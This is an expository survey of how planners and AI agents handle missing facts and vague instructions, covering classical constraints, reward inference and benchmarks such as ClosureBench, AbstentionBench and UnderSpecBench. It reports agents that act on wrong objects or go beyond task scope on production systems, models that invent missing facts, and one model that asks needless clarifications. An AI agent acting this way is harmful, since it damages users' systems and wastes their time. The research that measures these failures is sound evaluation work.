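McCarthy's frame default, the rule that things normally stay as they are, doesn't fill this gap because it only helps predict what will happen. With it, the softbot can predict that the thesis will still be there tomorrow if nothing deletes it. The softbot also has a description of its delete command, so it can predict that deleting the thesis will destroy it. Both predictions are correct, but neither gives it a reason to avoid deleting the thesis. The softbot needs a separate rule about what the user wants, such as "the user wants everything she didn't mention to stay as it is". That rule can be wrong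 even when the prediction is right. For example, milk will stay in the fridge if nobody moves it, but people don't want it to stay there for ever.

### Two defaults about permission

One way to handle actions the user doesn't mention is to decide in advance whether they are allowed. One rule allows whatever the user has not forbidden, which treats her list of prohibitions as complete. The opposite rule forbids whatever she has not allowed, which treats her list of permissions as complete. The rules conflict on every action that is on neither list.

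Suppose the engineer writes, "Delete the test databases nobody uses. Don't touch gamma."

| Action | Not forbidden, so allowed | Not allowed, so forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Delete gamma | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Delete alpha, if nobody uses it | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete alpha's backups | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Read the schedule of automatic jobs | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Copy beta to cheap storage first | Allowed | Forbidden |

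Under the first rule, the company could lose its backups. To prevent that, the engineer would have to list everything she wants to keep, with no clear point at which the list is complete. The second rule protects the backups but also blocks the two steps that would have made the deletion safer. An assistant that isn't allowed to read the schedule can't discover the twice-yearly job, so it must either stop or rely on the log it already has. Under this rule, the engineer would have to spell out permissions that no human colleague would need.

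The engineer allowed the assistant to delete unused test databases, so whether it may delete beta depends on whether beta is one. That is a question of fact, which neither rule can settle.

A stray warning is poor evidence that a user has listed everything she prohibits. Schulz and van Rooij discuss the answer "Not John" to the question of who passed. Assuming that as few people passed as possible gives the absurd result that nobody did. An earlier proposal makes the opposite assumption for negative answers and concludes that everybody except John passed. Most of the people Schulz and van Rooij consulted found this reading unusual and took the speaker to have no further information. By analogy, the assistant can infer very little about beta from "Don't touch gamma".

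A developer can set different defaults for different kinds of action. An assistant could treat reading as allowed unless someone forbids it, but require permission for deletion. The developer could write these rules down in advance, though someone would still have to decide which default applies to which kinds of action.

### Dont-disturb and restore

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint so that a planner could respect limits without having to work out the value of every possible outcome.

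The stronger one, **dont-disturb(C)**, protects a condition C throughout the plan. A plan satisfies it if every instance of C that holds at the start still holds after each action. To stop the softbot from destroying files that have no backup, for example, one writes

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

which means that each file must either be on tape or still exist. This constraint overrides the user's goal. If the softbot can reduce disk use only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse the request.

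The softbot doesn't have to repair violations that existed before it started. If all of Gore's files must be unreadable to others and one is already readable, the softbot can leave that file alone. Two dont-disturb constraints can never conflict, because a planner can always satisfy both by doing nothing.

The weaker constraint, **restore(C)**, applies only at the end of the plan, when every instance of C that held at the start must hold again unless the user's goal rules it out. With restore(compressed(f)), the softbot may uncompress old mail files to search them but should compress them again afterwards. The goal takes priority because Weld and Etzioni assume that someone who gives a direct order cares more about the result than about tidiness.

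To enforce dont-disturb, the planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. It works out the circumstances in which any of the action's effects would break a constraint. If there are any, it has four options:

1. **Disavow.** The harmful effect was already true at the start, so the action makes nothing worse.
2. **Confront.** The effect occurs only under some condition, so the planner makes sure that the condition is false.
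3. **Evade.** The planner arranges the surroundings so that the effect no longer breaks the constraint.
4. **Refuse.** The planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

If `paper.tex` has no backup, the planner can't disavow the effect of `rm paper.tex`, because the file exists, or confront it, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally. It can evade the problem by first copying the file to tape, or refuse to use the command.

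For restore, the planner first finds a safe plan without considering tidiness. It then adds a clean-up goal for each mess the plan makes, and abandons any it can't achieve. Cleaning up can itself make a mess, as when wiping a counter drops crumbs on the floor, so the planner checks the clean-up actions too. It can still miss a tidy solution because it doesn't go back and choose a different main plan. Weld and Etzioni had not met this problem in the cases they tried, which they attribute to most actions in software and kitchens being reversible.

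The softbot accepts any plan that achieves the goal and meets the written constraints, so it treats anything they don't forbid as allowed. If nobody writes a constraint about backups on tape, it is free to erase the tapes.

Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to represent harm. Some goals legitimately use things up, as making an omelette uses up eggs, and an agent may have to examine every possible plan to limit waste. They also considered an agent that prevents people from harming themselves, but expected users to find it extremely annoying. They said the most important question was how to do without the assumptions that the agent has complete information and that nothing else changes the world.

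Suppose the company adds a constraint that every database a job reads must continue to exist. A planner that assumes its information is complete will conclude from the missing entry for the twice-yearly job that no job reads beta, so deleting beta breaks no constraint. If it instead treats the missing entry as unknown, it can't show that the deletion is allowed, and it has to check whether any job reads beta, find a plan that avoids the problem, or refuse. Even a well-chosen constraint gives no protection if the planner assumes it has complete information about the facts the constraint depends on.

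### Unmentioned features as uncertain

Later researchers tried to avoid writing every limit by hand. They mostly worked with reward functions, formulas that score how well a machine is doing. A typical reward function counts features, such as steps taken or patches of grass crossed, and multiplies each count by a weight. If the designer gives a feature no weight, the machine treats it as neither good nor bad.

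*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the danger with a robot whose designer expects it to encounter only grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She sets no penalty for lava, so when the robot meets lava in the real world, it drives straight through.

Their solution treats the designer's formula as evidence about what she wants, in light of the surroundings she had in mind. They assume that a designer tends to choose a formula that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If w is the set of weights she wrote and w* the set that expresses her real wishes, then

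P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ])

where φ counts the features that a robot following w meets in training, E takes the average, and β sets how skilled the designer is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from w to w*. There was no lava in training, so every possible weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The designer's formula therefore gives the robot no information about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was before.

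Suppose the direct route takes four steps, one of them through lava, and the detour takes seven. Each step subtracts 1 point, and the robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. The direct route scores −4 on average and the detour scores −7, so a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. The direct route could score as low as −14, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use worst-case planning for this reason. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions.

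Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to how people interpret language, with the designer as the speaker. In the exam example, though, the hearer treats an omission as a denial because the speaker knew the answer and had a reason to give it. The designer had no reason to mention lava, so the robot should not conclude anything from the omission.

In simulations, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the formula literally. The method still worked when the robot had no lava detector and had only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier had first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as the target. With inverse reward design, the sorted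 squares made it harder to find weights that matched the intended behaviour and to estimate how uncertain those weights were.

The same caution that makes the robot avoid lava would also make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

The method also relies on a complete list, but of features rather than prohibitions. The robot can be uncertain about the weight on lava only if something in its measurements distinguishes lava from other terrain. The true reward, or something close to it, must also be among the formulas it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that records terrain as red, green and blue values, and probably no weighted sum of those values would express what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise infers the true reward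 from a given set of possible ones.

### Wishes inferred from the state of the world

A user's surroundings may reveal wishes that she never states. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot whose user, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is intact. Careless walking would most likely have broken it, so she probably cares about it.

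Their algorithm considers the possible pasts that could have led to the present state, and looks for the reward weights θ that make this state, s₀, most likely:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past, s₀ | θ), summed over all possible pasts

It then adds these weights to the reward Alice specified. Shah and colleagues compared it with a robot that follows the specified reward, one that penalises any change in the features, and one that penalises making states harder to reach.

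| Test | Stated reward only | Penalise change | Penalise lost options | Infer from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's usual path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a new battery, not mentioned in the task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
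| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The rule that the user wants everything unmentioned to stay the same can go wrong, as it did with the toy train. The robot that penalised change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery test, both penalising robots treated using up a battery as damage, so they let the train stop.

The method failed on the distant vase because Alice would never have gone near it, so the fact that it was intact was no evidence that she cared about it. When the algorithm wasn't given Alice's starting position, it included pasts in which she might have broken the vase, and the robot then avoided it. The method succeeded with the apples, but a robot that infers tasks may perform one of them instead of the task its user set.

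*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which an untrodden carpet beside a paved path suggests that people have deliberately kept off it. The evidence is strong because they could easily have walked on the carpet. Beta's survival is weaker evidence, because alpha has survived just as long and perhaps nobody has got round to deleting either. If the company held a clean-up every year and someone chose to keep beta each time, an assistant could infer much more.

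Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the algorithm a hand-written list of features and full knowledge of how actions change the world. If the list has no feature for broken vases, the robot can't infer that Alice wants them intact. The algorithm also infers only those wishes that people's own actions have helped fulfil. Everyone wants oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is there in spite of what people do, so the algorithm would not infer that anyone wants it.

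In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained a model to simulate human actions backwards in time. In simulated physics environments, their algorithm could reproduce a skill from a single state sampled while an expert performed it. The designer no longer has to list the features, but the robot still depends on the learned ones, which may not capture something that was rare or absent in the data.

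## Tests of how language models treat missing facts

Anyone can read a classical planner's rule for missing facts in its code, but a language model has no such rule to read, so researchers have to infer how it treats missing facts from its answers. One correct answer is little evidence. If a model answers "unknown" when an engineer asks whether anyone uses beta, it may have taken into account that the log is incomplete, or it may answer "unknown" whenever a fact is missing. A tester can tell which by asking again with the same facts but a different rule for missing ones, or by changing the one fact that should matter and checking whether the answer changes.

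### One case under three rules

ClosureBench, a test by Belardinelli and colleagues, has 320 short scenarios from eight areas, such as hospital access and cloud deployment. Each scenario appears with the same facts under the open-world, closed-world and local closed-world assumptions, which makes 960 questions. The prompt gives the facts, the rules for deriving more facts, the assumption to use and the kinds of fact for which the record is complete. The model has to answer "true", "false" or "unknown".

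A program works out the correct answer in three steps:

1. Apply the rules to the stated facts until nothing new follows. If this yields the statement in question, the answer is "true".
2. If it doesn't, but the record explicitly denies the statement, the answer is "false".
3. If neither applies, the statement is missing, and the assumption in force decides whether the answer is "unknown" or "false".

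In the deployment example, a rule allows any service to deploy if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. The question is whether Service F, which has no recorded approval, may deploy. The rule does not apply without an approval, and nothing in the record denies permission, so the answer is "unknown" under the open-world assumption and "false" under the closed-world assumption. The local version declares the record complete for both approvals and permissions to deploy, so the answer is again "false". If only the record of approvals were complete, the answer would be "unknown", because the rule does not exclude other ways to get permission.

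The answer depends on the assumption in 192 of the 320 scenarios, while the record alone settles it in the other 128. Each scenario has three versions, which makes 960 questions. A model that ignored the assumption and called every missing fact "unknown" would still get 70% of them right. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore count a scenario as correct only if the model answers all three versions correctly. They call the result for the 192 scenarios "core switch accuracy", and a model that ignored the assumption in this way would score zero on it.

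The table gives average scores over three runs. The last two columns cover questions about missing facts under the local closed-world assumption.

| Model | All questions | Core switch | Correct when the fact should count as false | Correct when it should stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.86% | 99.31% | 99.65% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.59% | 78.47% | 56.95% | 100% |
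| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.61% | 77.43% | 62.15% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.31% | 68.75% | 49.65% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 80.38% | 27.60% | 31.60% | 31.25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.18% | 18.23% | 4.51% | 52.43% |

Llama 4 Scout scored 71%, but a model that ignores the closed-world assumption could score 70%. Mistral Medium and the two DeepSeek models never treated a missing fact as false when it should have stayed open, but they left open between 38% and 50% of the facts they should have treated as false, even though every prompt stated that, where the record is complete, a missing fact is false and needs no explicit denial. Mistral Small made both kinds of error about equally often.

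Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear and the answer key is sound. It also shows that skill at this task doesn't simply follow general ability, since Maverick dates from 2025 and the DeepSeek V4 models from 2026. Some scores are also sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When Belardinelli and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 16 points of core switch accuracy but only 3 points overall.

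### From answers to actions

Belardinelli and colleagues adapted the scenarios to three situations that an agent might face. In one, the model has to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. In another, it draws on two sources, one complete for certain kinds of fact and one partial, and has to say which source it relied on and how it treated the missing fact. The third is a three-turn conversation in which no records are complete at first, then all are, and then only some are. In half of these conversations, the records that are complete in the third turn still cover the fact in question, so the model should keep its answer of "false".

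| Model | Asks when it should deny | Leaves a fact open despite a complete source | Closes a fact on the word of a partial source | Drops a "false" it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 23.4% | 28.6% | 0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 14.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 21.1% | 4.7% | 29.7% | 18.0% |
| Mistral Small | 39.0% | 77.0% | 8.5% | 78.7% |
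| Llama 4 Scout | 45.6% | 71.1% | 2.7% | 97.3% |

In most of these errors, the model again treats a fact as unknown when the record settles it. An agent would then ask about an approval when it already had grounds to refuse, which wastes time but deploys nothing. The exception is DeepSeek V4 Flash. When given two sources, it treated a fact's absence from the partial one as proof that the fact was false in 29.7% of the relevant cases, although it had never treated an unknown fact as settled in the basic test. An assistant that made this mistake with an incomplete access log would delete beta.

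A model could also give the correct final answer while using the sources wrongly. Mistral Medium got the truth value right in 92% of the two-source questions, but got the truth value, the source and the treatment of absence all right in only 79%. Llama 4 Scout got all three turns right in exactly half of the conversations. A model would get the same score if it went back to "unknown" whenever the list of complete records shrank, without checking what was still on it.

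Belardinelli and colleagues generated the text from templates. They tested six models, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the models used no tools. They also stated in the prompt which records were complete, whereas an agent reading a company's access log usually has to find that out or guess. ClosureBench therefore measures whether a model follows a rule it has been given about missing facts, and a model could do well on it and still wrongly assume that an access log is complete.

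### Questions with a piece missing

ClosureBench offers "unknown" as one of three answers, an option that people asking for help rarely give. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise questions they can't properly answer. In one example, a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. The test counts a reply as abstaining if it avoids a definite answer, for instance by asking for the weight or explaining what is missing.

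The benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack context or leave the user's intention unclear, while others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Kirichenko and colleagues made ordinary maths problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

None of the models abstained reliably across the datasets. Larger models were hardly better, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as often as the version with 8 billion. Kirichenko and colleagues found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made two models abstain 24% less on average. These two abstained less even in maths, where the training had made them more accurate on answerable problems. The models often invented the missing numbers.

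The reasoning models expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, yet fail to abstain. This suggests that part of the problem is that models don't act on their doubt when they reply. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

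The comparison of reasoning training uses only two pairs of models, and all the models date from 2024 or early 2025. Developers may have changed how they train models to handle such questions since then. Another language model graded the replies, and its grades matched human labels 88% of the time.

On these questions, the models filled gaps that they should have left open, while most models tested on ClosureBench made the opposite error. The format may explain much of the difference. ClosureBench draws attention to missing facts and gives models a word for them, whereas the dog's owner asks for a number without mentioning the gap, so the model has to notice it. A model's caution on ClosureBench is therefore poor evidence that it would be cautious with the engineer's request, which doesn't mention the gap in the log either.

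### Taking back a default

An assistant that relies on default rules also has to withdraw a conclusion when it learns of an exception. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested this with generics, which are general statements that allow exceptions, such as "Birds fly". It tested 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 20 patterns of inference. Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% on the 15 patterns that experts agree about, compared with 50% for guessing.

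The models usually handled an exception well if the question stated it. When told that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety doesn't fly, they correctly declined, 87% of the time on average, to conclude that Tweety flies. They had more trouble recognising that a default conclusion is only provisional. Asked whether "Chuck is cute" follows *deductively* from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", models should answer no, since some cats may not be cute. They answered no to questions of this form only 25% of the time. They may have read "cats" as "all cats", though Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that some models may simply tend to answer yes.

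These questions give the model every fact before it answers. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) instead reveals the facts one at a time. Its program generates conversations about made-up things, with names like "Kitylu", so that a model can't rely on what it has learned about real things such as penguins. After each new fact, the model answers whether a claim holds. In the tests of default rules, it also classifies the new fact as strengthening the claim, weakening it or making no difference.

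GPT-5.1 almost always kept its answer when a new fact supported a claim it had accepted, but it changed its answer only 3.5% of the time when a new fact defeated the claim. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of such defeating facts as weakening the claim, yet it abandoned the claim in only 20.3% of cases. An assistant that behaved this way could agree that the twice-yearly job is a reason not to delete beta and still keep beta on the deletion list.

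Gemma 4 31B did much better, with accuracy only 9 percentage points lower on facts that defeated its belief than on facts that supported it. Qwen3-32B's gap was 67 points, but it fell to about 1 point when the model reasoned at length before answering. Reasoning helped this model withdraw default assumptions, although on AbstentionBench reasoning training made models worse at reporting that information was missing. GPT-5-mini's gap also nearly disappeared in a simpler test, in which members of a category inherit its properties unless something blocks the inheritance.

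The order of the questions also affects the models' answers, so these results don't by themselves show that the models knew the right answer and failed to act on it. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the new fact before asking about the claim, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy in recognising that the fact weakened the claim fell from 97% to 26%. They also didn't test people, who might find the longer conversations difficult. Some of those conversations involve chains of rules and sources of differing reliability, which makes them harder than a single exception about one database.

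Still, the results affect how to investigate a deletion. If an engineer tells the assistant about the job in the same conversation and it still proposes to delete beta, its earlier answer may be influencing it. Starting a new conversation with the job included would show whether the missing fact made the difference.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). But he should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Later versions of the question often put the car wash 100 metres away.

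People normally walk such short distances, so "walk" is a reasonable default. The exception does not appear in the question, so the assistant has to infer it from the purpose of the trip. This resembles McCarthy's qualification problem, since nobody asking for advice lists everything that has to be true for a plan to work.

For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to the models through Opper, a company that provides access to them. According to daily.dev's summary, 11 of the 53 answered correctly on a single try, and five did so in all ten repetitions. Those five were Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Of 10,000 people who took the same test, 71.5% said "drive".

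Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a small, older model, and its perfect score raises the question of whether a model can answer "drive" without taking the car into account. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Model Says Walk* that it can. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models with downloadable weights favoured "walk". If a model's answer were based on the fact that the car must be there, the distance would make no difference.

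Every model's preference for walking fell as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Mentioning the car wash only shifted the whole preference curve towards driving. The six models that failed at 100 metres switched to "drive" between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B recommended driving at every distance, but its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to change its answer.

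### Removing the requirement

A better test also asks about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car no longer has to be there, so the answer should change to "walk". Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, covering several kinds of unstated requirement, and had people check them. They scored each model by its selectivity:

S = P(acts on the requirement | it applies) − P(acts on the requirement | it does not apply)

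In the car-wash pair, a model acts on the requirement by answering "drive". A model that always gives that answer gets every car-wash question right but has a selectivity of zero. Li and colleagues tested the versions of ten models available in July 2026, and these five show the range of results.

| | Acts on the requirement when it applies | Acts on it when it does not apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
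| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models invented a requirement more often than they missed one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one but ranked fourth because it often acted on requirements that no longer applied. The human figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed.

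Models still make the original mistake. When an object had to be at the destination, as with the car, they acted on that requirement only 73% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so 47% of the time. The average was at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

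Newer models also struggle when the question is designed to distract them. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, identifying the problem and rejecting the plan in 54.8% of cases, while GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These rates don't show how often the models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a model had already failed on.

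Some models pointed out the problem and then helped anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 86% of the cases where it recognised the trap. Models that had failed could usually supply the underlying facts when Wu and colleagues later asked about them without the distracting task. As with the defeated claims in DERELAB, having the relevant fact often did not change the answer.

### Do better prompts help?

Wu and colleagues report that simple additions to the prompt substantially reduced these failures. But every request in their test contains a trap, so a prompt that makes a model treat everything as a trap could also raise its score. Li and colleagues used their pairs to check for this. They tried three prompts on four models, asking for step-by-step reasoning, a list of necessary conditions, or the goal broken into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, and the gain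 was small (0.04). Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions didn't change its accuracy when a requirement applied, but made it 5 percentage points more likely to act on a requirement that didn't apply.

A fourth prompt included an instruction to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 was 31 points more likely to act on a requirement that did not apply and no better at identifying real ones.

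A prompt that works in isolation may also fail inside a product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials when given a short structured prompt. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt written for a real application, it answered correctly in 0% to 30% of trials, depending on the version of the longer prompt.

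## Tests of assistants given incomplete instructions

If an agent with access to a company's systems mishandles a missing detail, it can delete the wrong thing, not just give a wrong answer. Researchers have therefore begun to give agents incomplete instructions and record what they do. UnderSpecBench, which Ji and colleagues published in July 2026, tests how agents handle routine work on running software, such as deleting old branches of a code repository, restarting a service or silencing an alert.

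### 69 tasks, each worded 32 ways

Ji and colleagues based each of their 69 tasks on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. For each task they wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 others by swapping phrases, which makes 2,208 prompts. The wording varies in three respects:

- **Intent** (four levels): how clearly the user states the action. The vaguer levels strip out context and add hints that the system is in production.
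- **Target** (four levels): how precisely the user identifies the object, from a full and unique name down to phrases like "the old one", which fit several objects.
- **Blast radius** (two levels): whether the instruction places the action on a contained system, or on a shared or production system where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

Runs of a task differ only in the wording of the instructions. Each run starts from the same files and services in an isolated container, where the agent can run commands without approval. After each run, a program records whether the agent did the intended action, whether it touched a wrong object, and whether it did anything broader or more destructive than the task required. A run counts as a safe success only if the agent did the intended action without touching a wrong object or exceeding what the task required. The program checks actual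 side effects, so an agent can't improve its score by describing its work well.

The test covered three models in three harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model's commands and returns the results.

| Harness and model | Safe success, all runs | Crossed a boundary, all runs | Crossed a boundary, when the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% |
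| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives the rate of boundary violations as 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but that range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The metrics section counts every run in which the agent acted as either a safe success or a violation. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 crossed a boundary in 27.0% of all runs and succeeded safely in 21.4%, so it acted in 48.4% of runs, and violations made up 55.8% of those.

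The lower figures estimate how often an instruction of this kind leads to an unwanted change, while the higher ones indicate how far to trust an agent that has already acted. DeepSeek V4 had the highest numbers of both safe successes and violations, because it acted in 83% of runs. A test that counted only completed tasks would have made it look like the best of the five.

### What each kind of vagueness does

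The next table compares the clearest and vaguest wording in each respect, with all five configurations pooled. DeepSeek V4 has more weight than the others in these averages.

| Wording | Agent acts | Safe, when it acts | Wrong object, when it acts | Too broad, when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: named → unclear | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent: explicit → vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
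| Blast radius: contained → shared | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

An unclear target did by far the most harm. In the logs, the agents picked a plausible object from the surrounding files and acted on it without checking. The fall to 8.6% is partly due to the test's design. At the vaguest level, several objects fit the description but the program accepts only one, so even an agent that reasons well will often pick the wrong one. The agents could still have held off from acting, but they acted in 59.5% of those runs.

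Warnings of danger made almost no difference, and none of the five configurations became much more careful. When the instruction placed the action on a shared or production system, the agents acted 1.5 percentage points less often, and refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. Ji and colleagues note that two levels make a weaker contrast than four. The system also stayed the same whatever the instruction claimed, so an agent that inspected it may have found little to confirm the warning.

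The real danger depended more on the task. Agents went beyond the necessary scope 14.4% of the time on tasks such as closing issues or moving project cards, where each action changes one object. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect many services.

Agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, but their questions did not increase steadily as the intent became vaguer. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked questions in 30%, 34%, 63% and 50% of runs as the intent went from explicit to vague. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent missing a target has an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means, while an agent given a vague purpose has nothing specific to ask about. If so, the engineer's assistant is more likely to ask which databases she means than why she wants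 them gone.

Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Each run also ends if the model asks a question, so the test can't show whether an answer would have helped.

### From a shade of blue to an appropriate colour

LHAW, by Pu and colleagues, does supply answers. To make an incomplete instruction, a language model first marks the pieces of information in a complete one. It scores each piece for how much its loss would matter and how easily an agent could guess it, and the program gives priority to

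criticality × (1 − guessability)

The model then removes one or two pieces and rewrites the instruction in one of three ways. One task asks the agent to format a spreadsheet, and loses both an exact colour and an alignment:

| Version | Header cells | Cell values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sky blue (#87CEEB) | Horizontally centred |
| Vague | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered" |
| Generic | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned" |
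| Deleted | No colour given | "in their cells" |

In the deleted version, the agent is told to make sure all cell values are in their cells, which is odd enough to suggest that something is missing. The generic version reads like an ordinary request that lets the agent choose the colour, although the agent is still scored against the original one.

In a trial with Gemini 3 Flash, the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% of tasks when information was deleted from the instructions, 27.5% with generic wording and 19.2% with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to guess confidently, while missing information is easier to notice. They used only deletion to build the final benchmark, so it may understate the trouble that ordinary vague requests cause.

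### What a question recovers

The final benchmark has 285 incomplete instructions from three existing tests. MCP-Atlas covers the use of external tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real code. The agents were tested both with and without a tool for asking questions. A language model played the user and answered only questions about the missing information. The table gives the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts, averaged across models.

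| Test | Complete instruction | Incomplete | Incomplete, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss on MCP-Atlas, a third on SWE-Bench Pro and a fifth on TheAgentCompany. The size of the losses depends on how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. Half of the MCP-Atlas instructions leave out something that agents had failed without in every earlier trial, compared with 31% on SWE-Bench Pro. On that half of MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 14% of tasks without questions and 76% with them.

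Models differed widely in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its MCP-Atlas attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. GPT-5.2 gained more in total but less from each question. A language model that reviewed the conversations judged that GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the attempts where it asked questions. Many questions also bundled several requests. In 48% of failed attempts that included questions, the reviewing model judged that the agent had asked too little.

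Notes about the user's availability also changed how often agents asked questions. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 MCP-Atlas attempts with each of several notes in its prompt. When the note described a user sitting with the agent and waiting to help, the agent asked 266 questions, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points. When the note described a busy executive, the agent asked 124 questions, and its progress rose by 16.7 points. The agent thus kept about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions, which suggests that it prioritized the most important gaps to some extent.

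### Asking, assuming or carrying on

An agent that writes a research report can also state its assumption and let the reader judge. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents do this. They first collected searches by three junior researchers who reworded their questions until they got a satisfactory answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording included information missing from the first, most often a limit on the topic (45% of those cases), a technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%).

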